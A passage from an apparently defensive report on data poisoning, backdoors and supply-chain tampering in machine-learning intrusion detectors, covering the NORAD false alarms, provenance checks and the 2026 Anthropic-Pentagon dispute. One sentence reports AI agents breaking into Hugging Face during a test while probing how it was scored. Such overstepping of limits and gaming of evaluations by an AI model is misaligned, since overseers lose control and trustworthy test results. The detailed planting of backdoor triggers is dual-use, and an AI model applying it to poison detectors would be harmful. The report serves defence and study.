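An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the false labels. Developers often test the detector on part of the same dataset, which contains the same false labels. When the detector wrongly reports the backup server, the test counts the answer as correct.

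### A backdoor that raises the alarm

A backdoor can also have "attack" as its target label. Training then gives the trigger a large positive weight instead of a negative one, so a harmless record that scores −4 without the trigger scores +4 with it.

An attacker who controls the labels can plant harmless records that carry the trigger and the label "attack". Smith and Ingram cite research from 2023 in which changing labels alone was enough to implant a trigger. Without control over labels, the attacker can put the trigger into genuine attacks, which the defender then labels correctly. The attacker only needs to send these attacks somewhere the defender collects them, such as a honeypot. As with the clean-label attacks that hide intrusions, this takes many records, or attacks that the detector classifies with low confidence. The fragments of "shockwave-flash" worked on Polygraph in much the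 same way, since they tied a harmless feature to a label that was correct for the flows as a whole.

If the victim's normal traffic already contains the trigger, the detector raises false alarms from the first day, and the operator may reject it before anyone relies on it. To keep the backdoor dormant, the attacker has to choose a trigger that the traffic does not yet contain. The attacker can then send harmless packets with the trigger at a chosen moment, or wait for it to appear in normal traffic, for instance when a program is updated. An operator can guard against the second case by running the detector on traffic from new software before installing that software across the network.

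Once somebody uses the backdoor, the false alarms are evidence of it. They come from unrelated machines and services but share one unusual value, which an analyst can find by comparing the flagged records with similar ones that raised no alarm. This comparison isn't possible when a backdoor hides intrusions, because there are no alerts to start from.

### False entries in shared warnings

Defenders warn one another about attacks by exchanging lists of indicators, such as the network address of a machine that sent malware or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Many organizations load these lists into their own systems automatically. If a forged entry names a legitimate address, it causes false alarms whenever a subscriber's machines contact that address, even if the subscriber's detectors are working properly. If the subscriber also uses the list as a filter, the forged entry blocks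 those connections.

An attacker needs an account that can contribute, or control of a trusted member's account. The attacker could also deceive an honest member, for example by sending attack traffic with a false return address so that the member reports somebody else's machine. None of the experiments discussed here tested this route, and the closest parallel is the allergy attack.

Forged entries are comparatively easy to trace if the feed records who contributed each one and when, because investigators can match an alert to the entry that triggered it. It also helps that the alarms begin at many subscribers at about the same time. Tracing is harder if a subscriber has used the indicators to label training data. The forged entry is then one of many labels the detector was trained on, and deleting it from the feed does not remove what the detector learned from it.

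### Live decoys

Live decoys require the least access. Many signatures are public, and anybody who can send packets to a network can send some that match them. The packets do no damage if they go to a machine that isn't vulnerable to the attack. A learned detector has no public signatures to match, but recordings of well-known attacks are a reasonable guess at what it will recognize.

A forged attack pattern lacks the consequences of a real attack. The target does not respond as a compromised machine would, and no new programs or connections appear on it. An analyst can check this for one alert in a few minutes, but not for thousands.

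Physical sensors have the same weakness, and even objects that nobody intended as decoys have triggered alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists two cases from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. In October 1979, a radar on the west coast picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. In both cases, senior officers held a conference to assess the threat. An adversary could launch something similar on purpose, but everyone would see where it came from.

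### What a flood of alarms costs

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 95 of them. The analysts can read 2,000 alerts a day, and they take them in no particular order. If *F* is the number of false alarms, and there are more alerts than they can read, the number of detected attacks they see is

95 × 2,000 / (95 + *F*)

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real attacks | Detected attacks that analysts read |
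|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019% | 1,900 | 4.8% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.94% | 19 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.095% | 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same rate as in the earlier example with 10,000 records, analysts on this network see 2 of the 95 attacks their detector has found. They could read every alarm only if the rate were about 0.019% or lower.

An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic by forging alarms. For the detector in the first row, about 8,100 forged alarms a day, less than 0.1% of the traffic, reduce the number of attacks that analysts see from 95 to 19. The detector still catches 95 attacks, so its measured detection rate does not change.

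Analysts sort alerts by urgency and group those that look alike, so 8,000 copies of one decoy would take up a single line on the screen. The attacker therefore has to vary the forged alarms or make them look more urgent than the real ones. Grouping also carries a risk, because if the operator tires of one kind of alarm and writes a rule to suppress it, a real attack of that kind will pass unseen.

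False alarms were a burden for analysts before anyone forged them. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed staff at security operations centres. They found that many alarms analysts called false positives were technically correct but were triggered by the organization's own harmless activity.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the US missile warning system after a series of false alerts. They reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about such readings and about changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have been a threat to North America.

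### The NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979

The best-documented case of attack data reaching a live warning system was an accident, and the computers involved used no machine learning. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack on the United States. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in his explanation for President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake. A White House aide, Odom (1979), forwarded that explanation in *NORAD False Alarm*. The system passed the warning, as designed, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

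The staff at NORAD could not tell at first that the attack was not real, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. But the satellites and radars also sent data directly to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed a discrepancy within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars detected none and the satellites showed no launches, though both were working normally. Senior officers conferred and declared the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

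By then, parts of the military had already reacted. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is the stronger evidence on this point because he gave it in a top-secret memorandum within two weeks of the event, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

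According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of the computers, and its output somehow reached the regular display. This account corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

An attacker could conveniently use a stored exercise as a forgery, because experts have already made it as realistic as they can. The attacker would need either access to the test system and a connection from there to the live one, or the help of an insider. After a false alarm, the defender can compare it with the library of exercises and with the raw sensor records, which don't contain the attack. Operators of network detectors face a similar, smaller risk when they replay recorded attacks as a test. If nobody marks the replayed traffic, it can be logged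 as a real attack and later end up in the training data.

NORAD responded by building a separate test centre for $16 million, and GAO expected that this type of false alert would not recur. Before the centre opened, the system at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one during a trial on 5 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The site was not yet in operation, so the report did not count as valid.

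The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip, but the design of a test message made them possible. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why officers recognized the error within minutes: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts received different numbers. NORAD then changed the format so that a line check no longer looked like an attack warning. GAO's later testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, shows that the repairs did not end false alarms.

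On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more because sunlight reflected from high clouds had reached its sensors at an unusual angle. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. That reasoning would not have helped in 1979, when test data produced a simulated attack as large as a real one. Officers could refute the 1979 alarm by checking the sensors, which were working correctly. Petrov's satellite sensors were the source of the error, so he had to rely on his judgement while he waited for ground radar, which never confirmed the attack.

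### Whether a forged alarm could lead to escalation

Those who fear escalation point to how little time leaders would have to respond. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, tells how Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the night about 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from waking Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. Whichever date is right, the six minutes it took to resolve the November alarm would have used up most or all of the time Brzezinski thought the president had.

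Precautions can also alarm the other side. Bombers with their engines running look like preparation for an attack. When journalists asked a US official about a possible chain reaction, the official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the November alarm within days. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same false alerts could have ended worse during a political crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

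War plans also matter. In 1979 Odom, the aide who forwarded Brown's explanation, objected to a new option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he thought warning systems were not good enough to establish that US missiles were under attack, and that the planned retaliation would hit empty Soviet silos. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought the option weakened the earlier safeguard of waiting for confirmation of an attack.

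The counterargument is that people and procedures stopped every one of these alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because only trained people could order any action and many steps remained between running engines and an attack. Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but saw no chance that they would lead to anything irreversible, because people would check the data.

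The record supports this reply up to a point. GAO counts five threat conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, and all five ended safely. That alone is weak evidence, because even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would have been a 59% chance that all five ended safely. The better evidence is that officers recognized the errors in November and June by comparing the warning with sensors that the error had not affected. This check would work just as well against a forgery that entered at the same point.

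But accidents are a weak test of what a deliberate forger could do, because they happen at random times and usually contain contradictions, like the stray twos of June 1980. A forger can wait for a crisis and try to make the data consistent. To deceive the officers of 1979, though, a forger would have had to falsify data from the satellites, the radars and several separate data links at once, which is far harder than poisoning one detector. The motive is also unclear, because a state that forges evidence of its own attack on a nuclear power invites retaliation. A third party might want two others to fight, but a more likely purpose is to distract the defenders from a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this possibility after noticing some confusion in the command posts even once officers had recognized the June data as false. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real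 attack that followed.

The safeguards also helped only when people waited for the checks before acting. In November 1979, the fighters and the president's command aircraft took off before the check was complete. In June 1980, NORAD held its fighters back, but the bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. Similarly, checking a network detector's alert can't prevent a response that the alert has already set off automatically.

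## Checking where the data, the model and the software came from

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker starts with some access, such as to a few hundred records, the labels or a honeypot. To find out who had such access to a particular detector, an evaluator needs its provenance, which is the documented origin and handling of its data, weights and surrounding software.

Many people may have handled the data, the model and the software. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organization to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that developers now rely on. The evaluator therefore has to choose which steps in the supply chain to check, and needs to know what each check cannot rule out.

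| Link | Possible tampering | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | A false copy, or planted records | Compare its hash with the makers' own | Records planted before publication |
| Sensor logs | Edited or deleted records | Sign records at the sensor, compare two sensors | Decoys that the sensor recorded correctly |
| Labelling contractor | False labels | Have somebody else relabel a sample | A few hundred false labels among millions |
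| Pretrained model | A backdoor in the weights | Supplier's signature and training records | Anything that happened before signing |
| Training code and libraries | Malicious packages, altered training code | Fixed versions, code review, inventory | Tampering nobody has reported yet |
| Model file | Program code that runs on opening | A format that holds only numbers | The numbers themselves |
| Hosting | A swapped file, a hijacked account | Fetch by hash and keep a copy | Tampering before the first download |
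| Updates | A poisoned new version, or an old flawed one | Approve and test every version | A trigger that the tests don't include |
| Insiders | Any of the above, with valid access | Access logs, a second person's approval | Two people working together |

The publicly known incidents come from companies and open-source projects. They show how each link in the supply chain can fail, but not how often military detectors are tampered with in this way.

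### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one label in a dataset of 13 million flows changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A buyer who recomputes the hash and gets the published value has the same file that the publisher hashed.

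The published value must come from somewhere the attacker does not control. Anybody who hosts a false copy of a well-known dataset can post the false copy's hash next to it. Digital signatures help here. The supplier keeps a secret key *k* and publishes a matching public key *K*. For a file *m* with hash H(*m*), the supplier computes a signature *σ*, and the buyer tests it:

*σ* = Sign(*k*, H(*m*))

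accept *m* only if Verify(*K*, H(*m*), *σ*) succeeds

Only someone who holds *k* can make a signature that passes, so a valid one shows that this exact file was signed with that key. The buyer still has to get *K* by a reliable route, and the supplier has to keep *k* secret. An old version's signature stays valid, so someone who controls the download page could serve last year's flawed detector as the current one unless the buyer also checks the version number.

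Neither method shows what happened to the file before the publisher hashed or signed it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence agency, makes this point in its guidance on AI supply chains and says that methods for recording every change to a dataset since its creation are still being developed.

### Records, sensors and labels

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some domains on these lists had expired and were for sale. Anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. They calculated that $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They found no evidence that anyone had done this. If the makers of a list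 publish a hash for every item, users can detect and reject substituted files, but the check also rejects images that a website has merely resized.

Datasets of network flows usually come as complete archives, so this route of attack matters more for detectors trained on images or on files collected from the web. If a malware collection identifies each file by its hash, users can already check whether a file has been changed.

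An armed force that collects its own records avoids the false copies. It can have each sensor sign its records, which exposes later editing, and compare two sensors' records of the same traffic. But a signed log is only an accurate record of what reached the sensor. Decoy traffic and attacks sent to a honeypot to plant a trigger both pass the signature check, because the sensor recorded them correctly.

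Labels are harder to verify because somebody has to repeat the work. Suppose a contractor has falsely labelled 650 flows out of 13 million, the number that was enough for a reliable brute-force backdoor in the Thales experiments. A second analyst relabels *n* flows chosen at random and recognizes every false label. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 650/13,000,000)ⁿ

With 10,000 flows the chance is 39%, and the analyst would need about 60,000 to reach 95%. A single wrong label would also look like an ordinary mistake. The buyer can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where a false label would do most harm, such as among flows labelled harmless from machines that were under attack at the time. This check cannot detect clean-label poisoning.

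### Model files that run code

Many model files can run code when they are opened, before the model has classified any data. Pickle, the standard way to save objects in the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include a call to almost any function on the machine. An attacker can add such a call to a model that otherwise works normally.

In February 2024, the software security company JFrog reported about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. One opened a connection that let a stranger run commands on the user's computer. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models there that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their pickle files were deliberately broken, so the scanner failed to read them properly. Python runs such a file one instruction at a time, so it executed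 the malicious code before it reached the break.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends file formats that hold weights and no executable code, and notes that they rarely have significant downsides. Safetensors, one such format, stores little more than the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. If a developer has to open an older format, the Directorate suggests using a setting that loads only the weights. This setting also needs up-to-date software. In April 2025 the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, disclosed that an attacker could run code despite the setting in versions up to 2.5.1.

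These formats protect the computer that opens the file, but they don't keep backdoors out of the detector, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware in the weights, but a second program then has to extract and run them.

Converting an old model file into a safe format creates another point of entry. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could submit a malicious model to Hugging Face's conversion service and take over the account the service used. The attacker could then have used that account to propose altered files to other people's model pages under a name the owners trusted.

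### Hosting platforms and libraries

In April 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported uploading a malicious model to Hugging Face and running it on the site's own servers, which gave them access that could have extended to other customers' models. In May they reported a similar flaw at Replicate, another hosting company, that could have let an attacker read what customers sent to their models and change the answers. Both companies had fixed the flaws by the time Wiz published them. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The evaluation organization METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That goal gives no particular reason to suspect that they altered models, but it does not rule it out.

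A buyer can limit this damage by downloading a model once, recording its hash and working from that copy. If a detector fetches its model from a website each time it starts, the model may change without the operator noticing.

Training also depends on software libraries, which the developer's tools download automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate cites a library compromised in 2024 that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on its users' computers. The directorate doesn't name the library, but the description fits Ultralytics, a popular package for recognizing objects in images. That December, attackers got into the automated process that built Ultralytics and added malicious code to the package that users installed, but not to the public source code.

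An analysis for the Python Package Index, the site that distributed the package, showed that the first bad releases had come through the project's normal publishing process, so they carried valid certificates of where they were built. Investigators later used these certificates to work out which step had failed, but a user who checked them before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

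For a detector, altered training code could be worse than a cryptocurrency miner, because a few lines in the data loader could add a trigger to some records in every training run. The stored dataset would be unchanged, so its hash would still be correct.

### Insiders and the logs that record them

ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in one of its research projects. It had dismissed the intern in August. The company denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products were not involved. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The reports describe disrupted training rather than a planted backdoor, and disruption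 is easier to notice because the model fails to improve as expected.

An access log records who opened or changed each file and when. Since an insider may also be able to edit the log, each entry *eᵢ* can carry a hash that depends on all the entries before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*)

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. If somebody alters entry 40, every hash from the 40th onwards stops matching. An administrator could recalculate the rest of the chain, so a second organization should keep a copy of the latest hash at regular intervals.

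Such a log helps most after somebody has become suspicious, because an engineer who is allowed to edit training data can tamper with it and leave an entry that looks like normal work. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes such tampering harder, provided that person reads the change. A reviewer can't read through 13 million flows, but can ask why 650 of them have new labels.

In the ByteDance case and the incidents with model files and libraries, the attackers interfered with training or spread ordinary malicious code, and none hid a trigger in a model's weights. Reese and colleagues describe a poisoned intrusion detection system that lets an attacker through, but only as a hypothetical example. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that earlier joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", but its case study on this gives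 no dataset, product or victim. Malware tends to be discovered because it connects to strange addresses or uses up computing power. A trigger does neither, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that hidden triggers are not being used than it would be for malware.

### Inventories and repeatable training

An inventory of everything that went into a software product is usually called a software bill of materials. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets and models. For a network detector, a useful inventory would give each dataset's version, hash, download date and labellers, along with any pretrained model, the exact training code and libraries, and the training settings.

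If researchers discover that one copy of a public dataset contains planted flows, an operator with an inventory can find the affected detectors the same day. The effects of tampering can spread through several generations of models. In the BadNets experiments, a backdoor in a classifier for American street signs still did damage after Gu and colleagues retrained the network for Swedish signs. An inventory that listed only the Swedish data would miss the source of the backdoor. An inventory also depends on the supplier's honesty and memory, since a buyer can check the listed parts but has no direct way to discover an unlisted one.

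Repeatable training partly provides that missing check. The supplier hands over the data, code and settings, the buyer retrains the model, and the two sets of weights should match. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends the same idea, which it calls reproducible builds, with a checksum to compare the results. A match is good evidence that nobody edited the weights after training or used undisclosed data.

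Training starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, so the two runs can match exactly only if the random number generator has the same starting number in both. Computers also round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the hash. The buyer can avoid this by fixing the order of operations, the library versions and the type of processor, though this makes training somewhat slower.

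Repeating the training would cost little for the Norwegian detector, which has roughly 10,500 weights, but for a very large model it may cost as much as the original training. If the buyer has to accept a near match, the evidence is much weaker, because two untampered runs also differ slightly and a backdoor can produce a difference just as small. Many suppliers will also refuse to hand over their training data.

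### A signed model that was poisoned first

The following case is invented, except for the effect of the poisoning. An attacker copies a public dataset of network flows, adds a timing trigger to 650 brute-force flows and labels them harmless. The attacker then uploads the altered dataset to a sharing site under the original name, with a hash that matches the altered file. A defence supplier downloads this copy in good faith, trains a detector on about 13 million flows, then tests and signs it. As in the Thales experiments, the detector classifies brute-force flows that carry the trigger as harmless.

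| The buyer's check | Result | Why the poisoned detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | Matches | The attacker posted the file and its hash together |
| Signature on the model | Valid | The supplier signed this very model |
| File format | Safe | The backdoor consists of ordinary weights |
| Component inventory | Complete | The dataset's name and version look right |
| Access logs | In order | Nobody at the supplier did anything improper |
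| Repeated training | Identical weights | The buyer used the same poisoned data |
| Accuracy test | Good | Few test records contain the trigger, and those have false labels too |

The attacker tampered with the data before the supplier downloaded it, so the supplier is as much a victim as the buyer. All the checks give correct results, but they show only that nothing changed after the download.

The buyer could expose the attack with one more comparison, by getting the hash from the dataset's original makers over a separate route. It would not match the hash of the supplier's copy. For a public dataset this takes a few minutes, and it is more useful than several of the checks in the table. It fails if the makers never published a hash, or if somebody planted the flows before the makers released the data. The evaluator then has no clean original to compare with and has to search the records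 or inspect the finished model.

### What official bodies ask for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They ask organizations to use reliable sources and to record the history of their data in a signed ledger that allows additions but no changes. Organizations should also verify hashes when they store or move data, and sign each revision of it. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known malicious material, although a supplier unaware of tampering could honestly sign such a certificate.

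The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on 16 October 2025 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026. It also covers models, software, hardware and outside services. It advises organizations to hold external data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to keep a register of approved model versions. It also recommends training models on different datasets and comparing their answers, since a poisoned model may stand out. Contracts with suppliers should cover matters such as audit rights and each party's responsibilities. The guidance warns that a comparison is worthless if the reference data is itself poisoned, and that it can be hard to verify how well the security tools now on sale work.

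Both documents are advisory and let each organization decide which measures come first. For a small network detector, using safe file formats, storing a copy of each download and getting a hash from the original makers take almost no effort. Repeating the training requires the supplier's cooperation and perhaps a few days. Relabelling a large sample takes the most work, but it is also the most useful measure where an outside company supplied the labels.

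Congress has begun to require some of this. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, including the weights and the training data. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning and other tampering in the supply chain. The Pentagon must then write it into its procurement rules, and it had to report its progress to Congress by 16 June 2026. Section 1513 binds only the Pentagon. A supplier must follow the framework once it appears in the procurement rules or in a contract, so an evaluator should read the detector's contract rather than assume that the law already covers it.

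### The supplier as the suspected attacker

Most of these checks guard against an outsider or a rogue employee. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) treated a supplier as the threat when it designated the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, not an attack detector, but any buyer of a model whose workings it cannot interpret faces the same problem of whether to trust the supplier.

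The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws.

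*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the government's case, which rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He thought the risk had grown because of the terms Anthropic insisted on and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

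Anthropic replied that it has no access to the model after handing it over. According to its head of public sector business, a deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. An update requires training a replacement model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. The government did not dispute that Anthropic lacks access.

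The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael still considered it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning" through a new version. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the lawyers argued at a hearing on 30 July that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware.

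All of this concerned what Anthropic might do. The government pointed to the commercial version of Claude refusing some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic helped resolve the refusals, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the agency had suspected malice. The court also found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that the company would commit covert sabotage.

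Judge Rita Lin remarked that the record did not explain why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. The government could have made a stronger technical argument by citing experiments with backdoored detectors, where ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. But that problem applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Excluding one company on these grounds leaves the Pentagon exposed in the same way to whichever company replaces it.

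On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that it did not fit the law the Pentagon had used. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement over a contract.

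On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The law refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the law requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, should mean something deceptive or subversive.

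Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The majority considered it enough that the company had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Neither ruling found that Anthropic had secretly tampered with a model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since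 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon may go on removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

Contractors may therefore have to find out whether the products they buy contain Claude, which is hard without a component inventory. The National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, any developer who can send out software updates is a potential supply-chain risk. The ruling could also affect companies that regularly retrain detectors for their customers, since they can send out such updates.

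## Searching the training data for planted examples

A defender who holds the training data can search the records themselves, whatever the paperwork shows about their origin. The easiest checks come first and don't require a model. The defender looks for duplicates and impossible values, rechecks a sample of the labels, and compares sources. The last step is to group records by how the trained detector reaches its answers. Hershkovitz warns that screening tools work poorly when an attacker has designed the planted samples to look valid. Grouping is the only one of these steps meant for such samples.

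Almost all the evidence comes from public datasets, and for the older grouping methods it comes mostly from pictures.

### Duplicates and odd values

An attacker may copy real attacks, add a trigger to the copies and label them harmless. Each copy then differs from its original in one or two fields and has the opposite label. To find such pairs, the defender ignores one field at a time and looks for records that match in all the others but have different labels. The Norwegian detector has 121 inputs, so this takes 121 passes through the data, which an ordinary computer can handle. Durations and similar figures seldom match exactly, so the defender has to round them first. The search fails if the attacker altered the original records and left no untouched copies. It also finds pairs that no attacker planted, because network traffic is repetitive.

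The defender can also look for impossible records, such as a flow whose minimum time-to-live exceeds its maximum. An attacker who edits the dataset directly may create such records, but so does faulty software. A trigger sent as real packets doesn't produce them.

The defender should also count how often each value of each field occurs under each label. The Norwegian trigger, a highest time-to-live of 66, is a possible value, since the counter goes up to 255. But a count would have shown roughly 19,000 flows with the value 66 and none labelled as an attack, although attacks make up about 3% of the dataset. A port that only a backup server uses would look just as one-sided, so such a count gives the defender only a lead. Counting fields one at a time would also miss a trigger that combines several ordinary values.

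### How many labels to recheck

Suppose a share *p* of the records have false labels. An analyst rechecks *n* records chosen at random and recognizes every false label. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, *n* has to satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. The table applies this to a training set of 13 million flows and assumes that each label takes a minute to check.

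| Share of false labels | False labels in 13 million flows | Labels to recheck | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130,000 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 13,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | about 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.001% | 130 | about 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

Rechecking 300 labels without finding a mistake makes it unlikely that more than 1% are false, which is worth an afternoon's work. But 1% would still be 130,000 flows, two hundred times as many as the Thales group needed for a reliable backdoor. At 0.001%, the share that group considered enough for a high success rate, an analyst who rechecked labels for about three years could expect to find three planted records. If honest mistakes affect one label in a thousand, the same sample would also contain about 300 of those, and the planted records would be hard to tell apart from them.

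The share of records with the trigger can also be larger than the share with false labels. In the Norwegian experiment, 1% of the flows carried the trigger, but only the malicious ones had a false label. If half of the flows with the trigger were malicious, an analyst would have to recheck about 600 labels instead of 300.

A random check is therefore good for ruling out crude tampering, but to find anything smaller, the defender has to choose which records the analyst looks at.

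### Comparing sources

If the data comes from several sources, the defender can train a model on all but one and run it on the one left out. An analyst then checks the records where the model confidently contradicts the label. The defender can also compare the counts described above across sources. A value that occurs in only one source's records, always with the same label, deserves attention. AIT-IDSv2, the dataset in the Norwegian study, combines eight runs of the same simulated attack with slight variations, so a defender could compare the runs.

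This works best against an attacker who can alter only one source. An attacker who publishes the whole dataset can spread the trigger evenly over all its parts. Networks also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering, so a model trained on one office's traffic may contradict many correct labels from another.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

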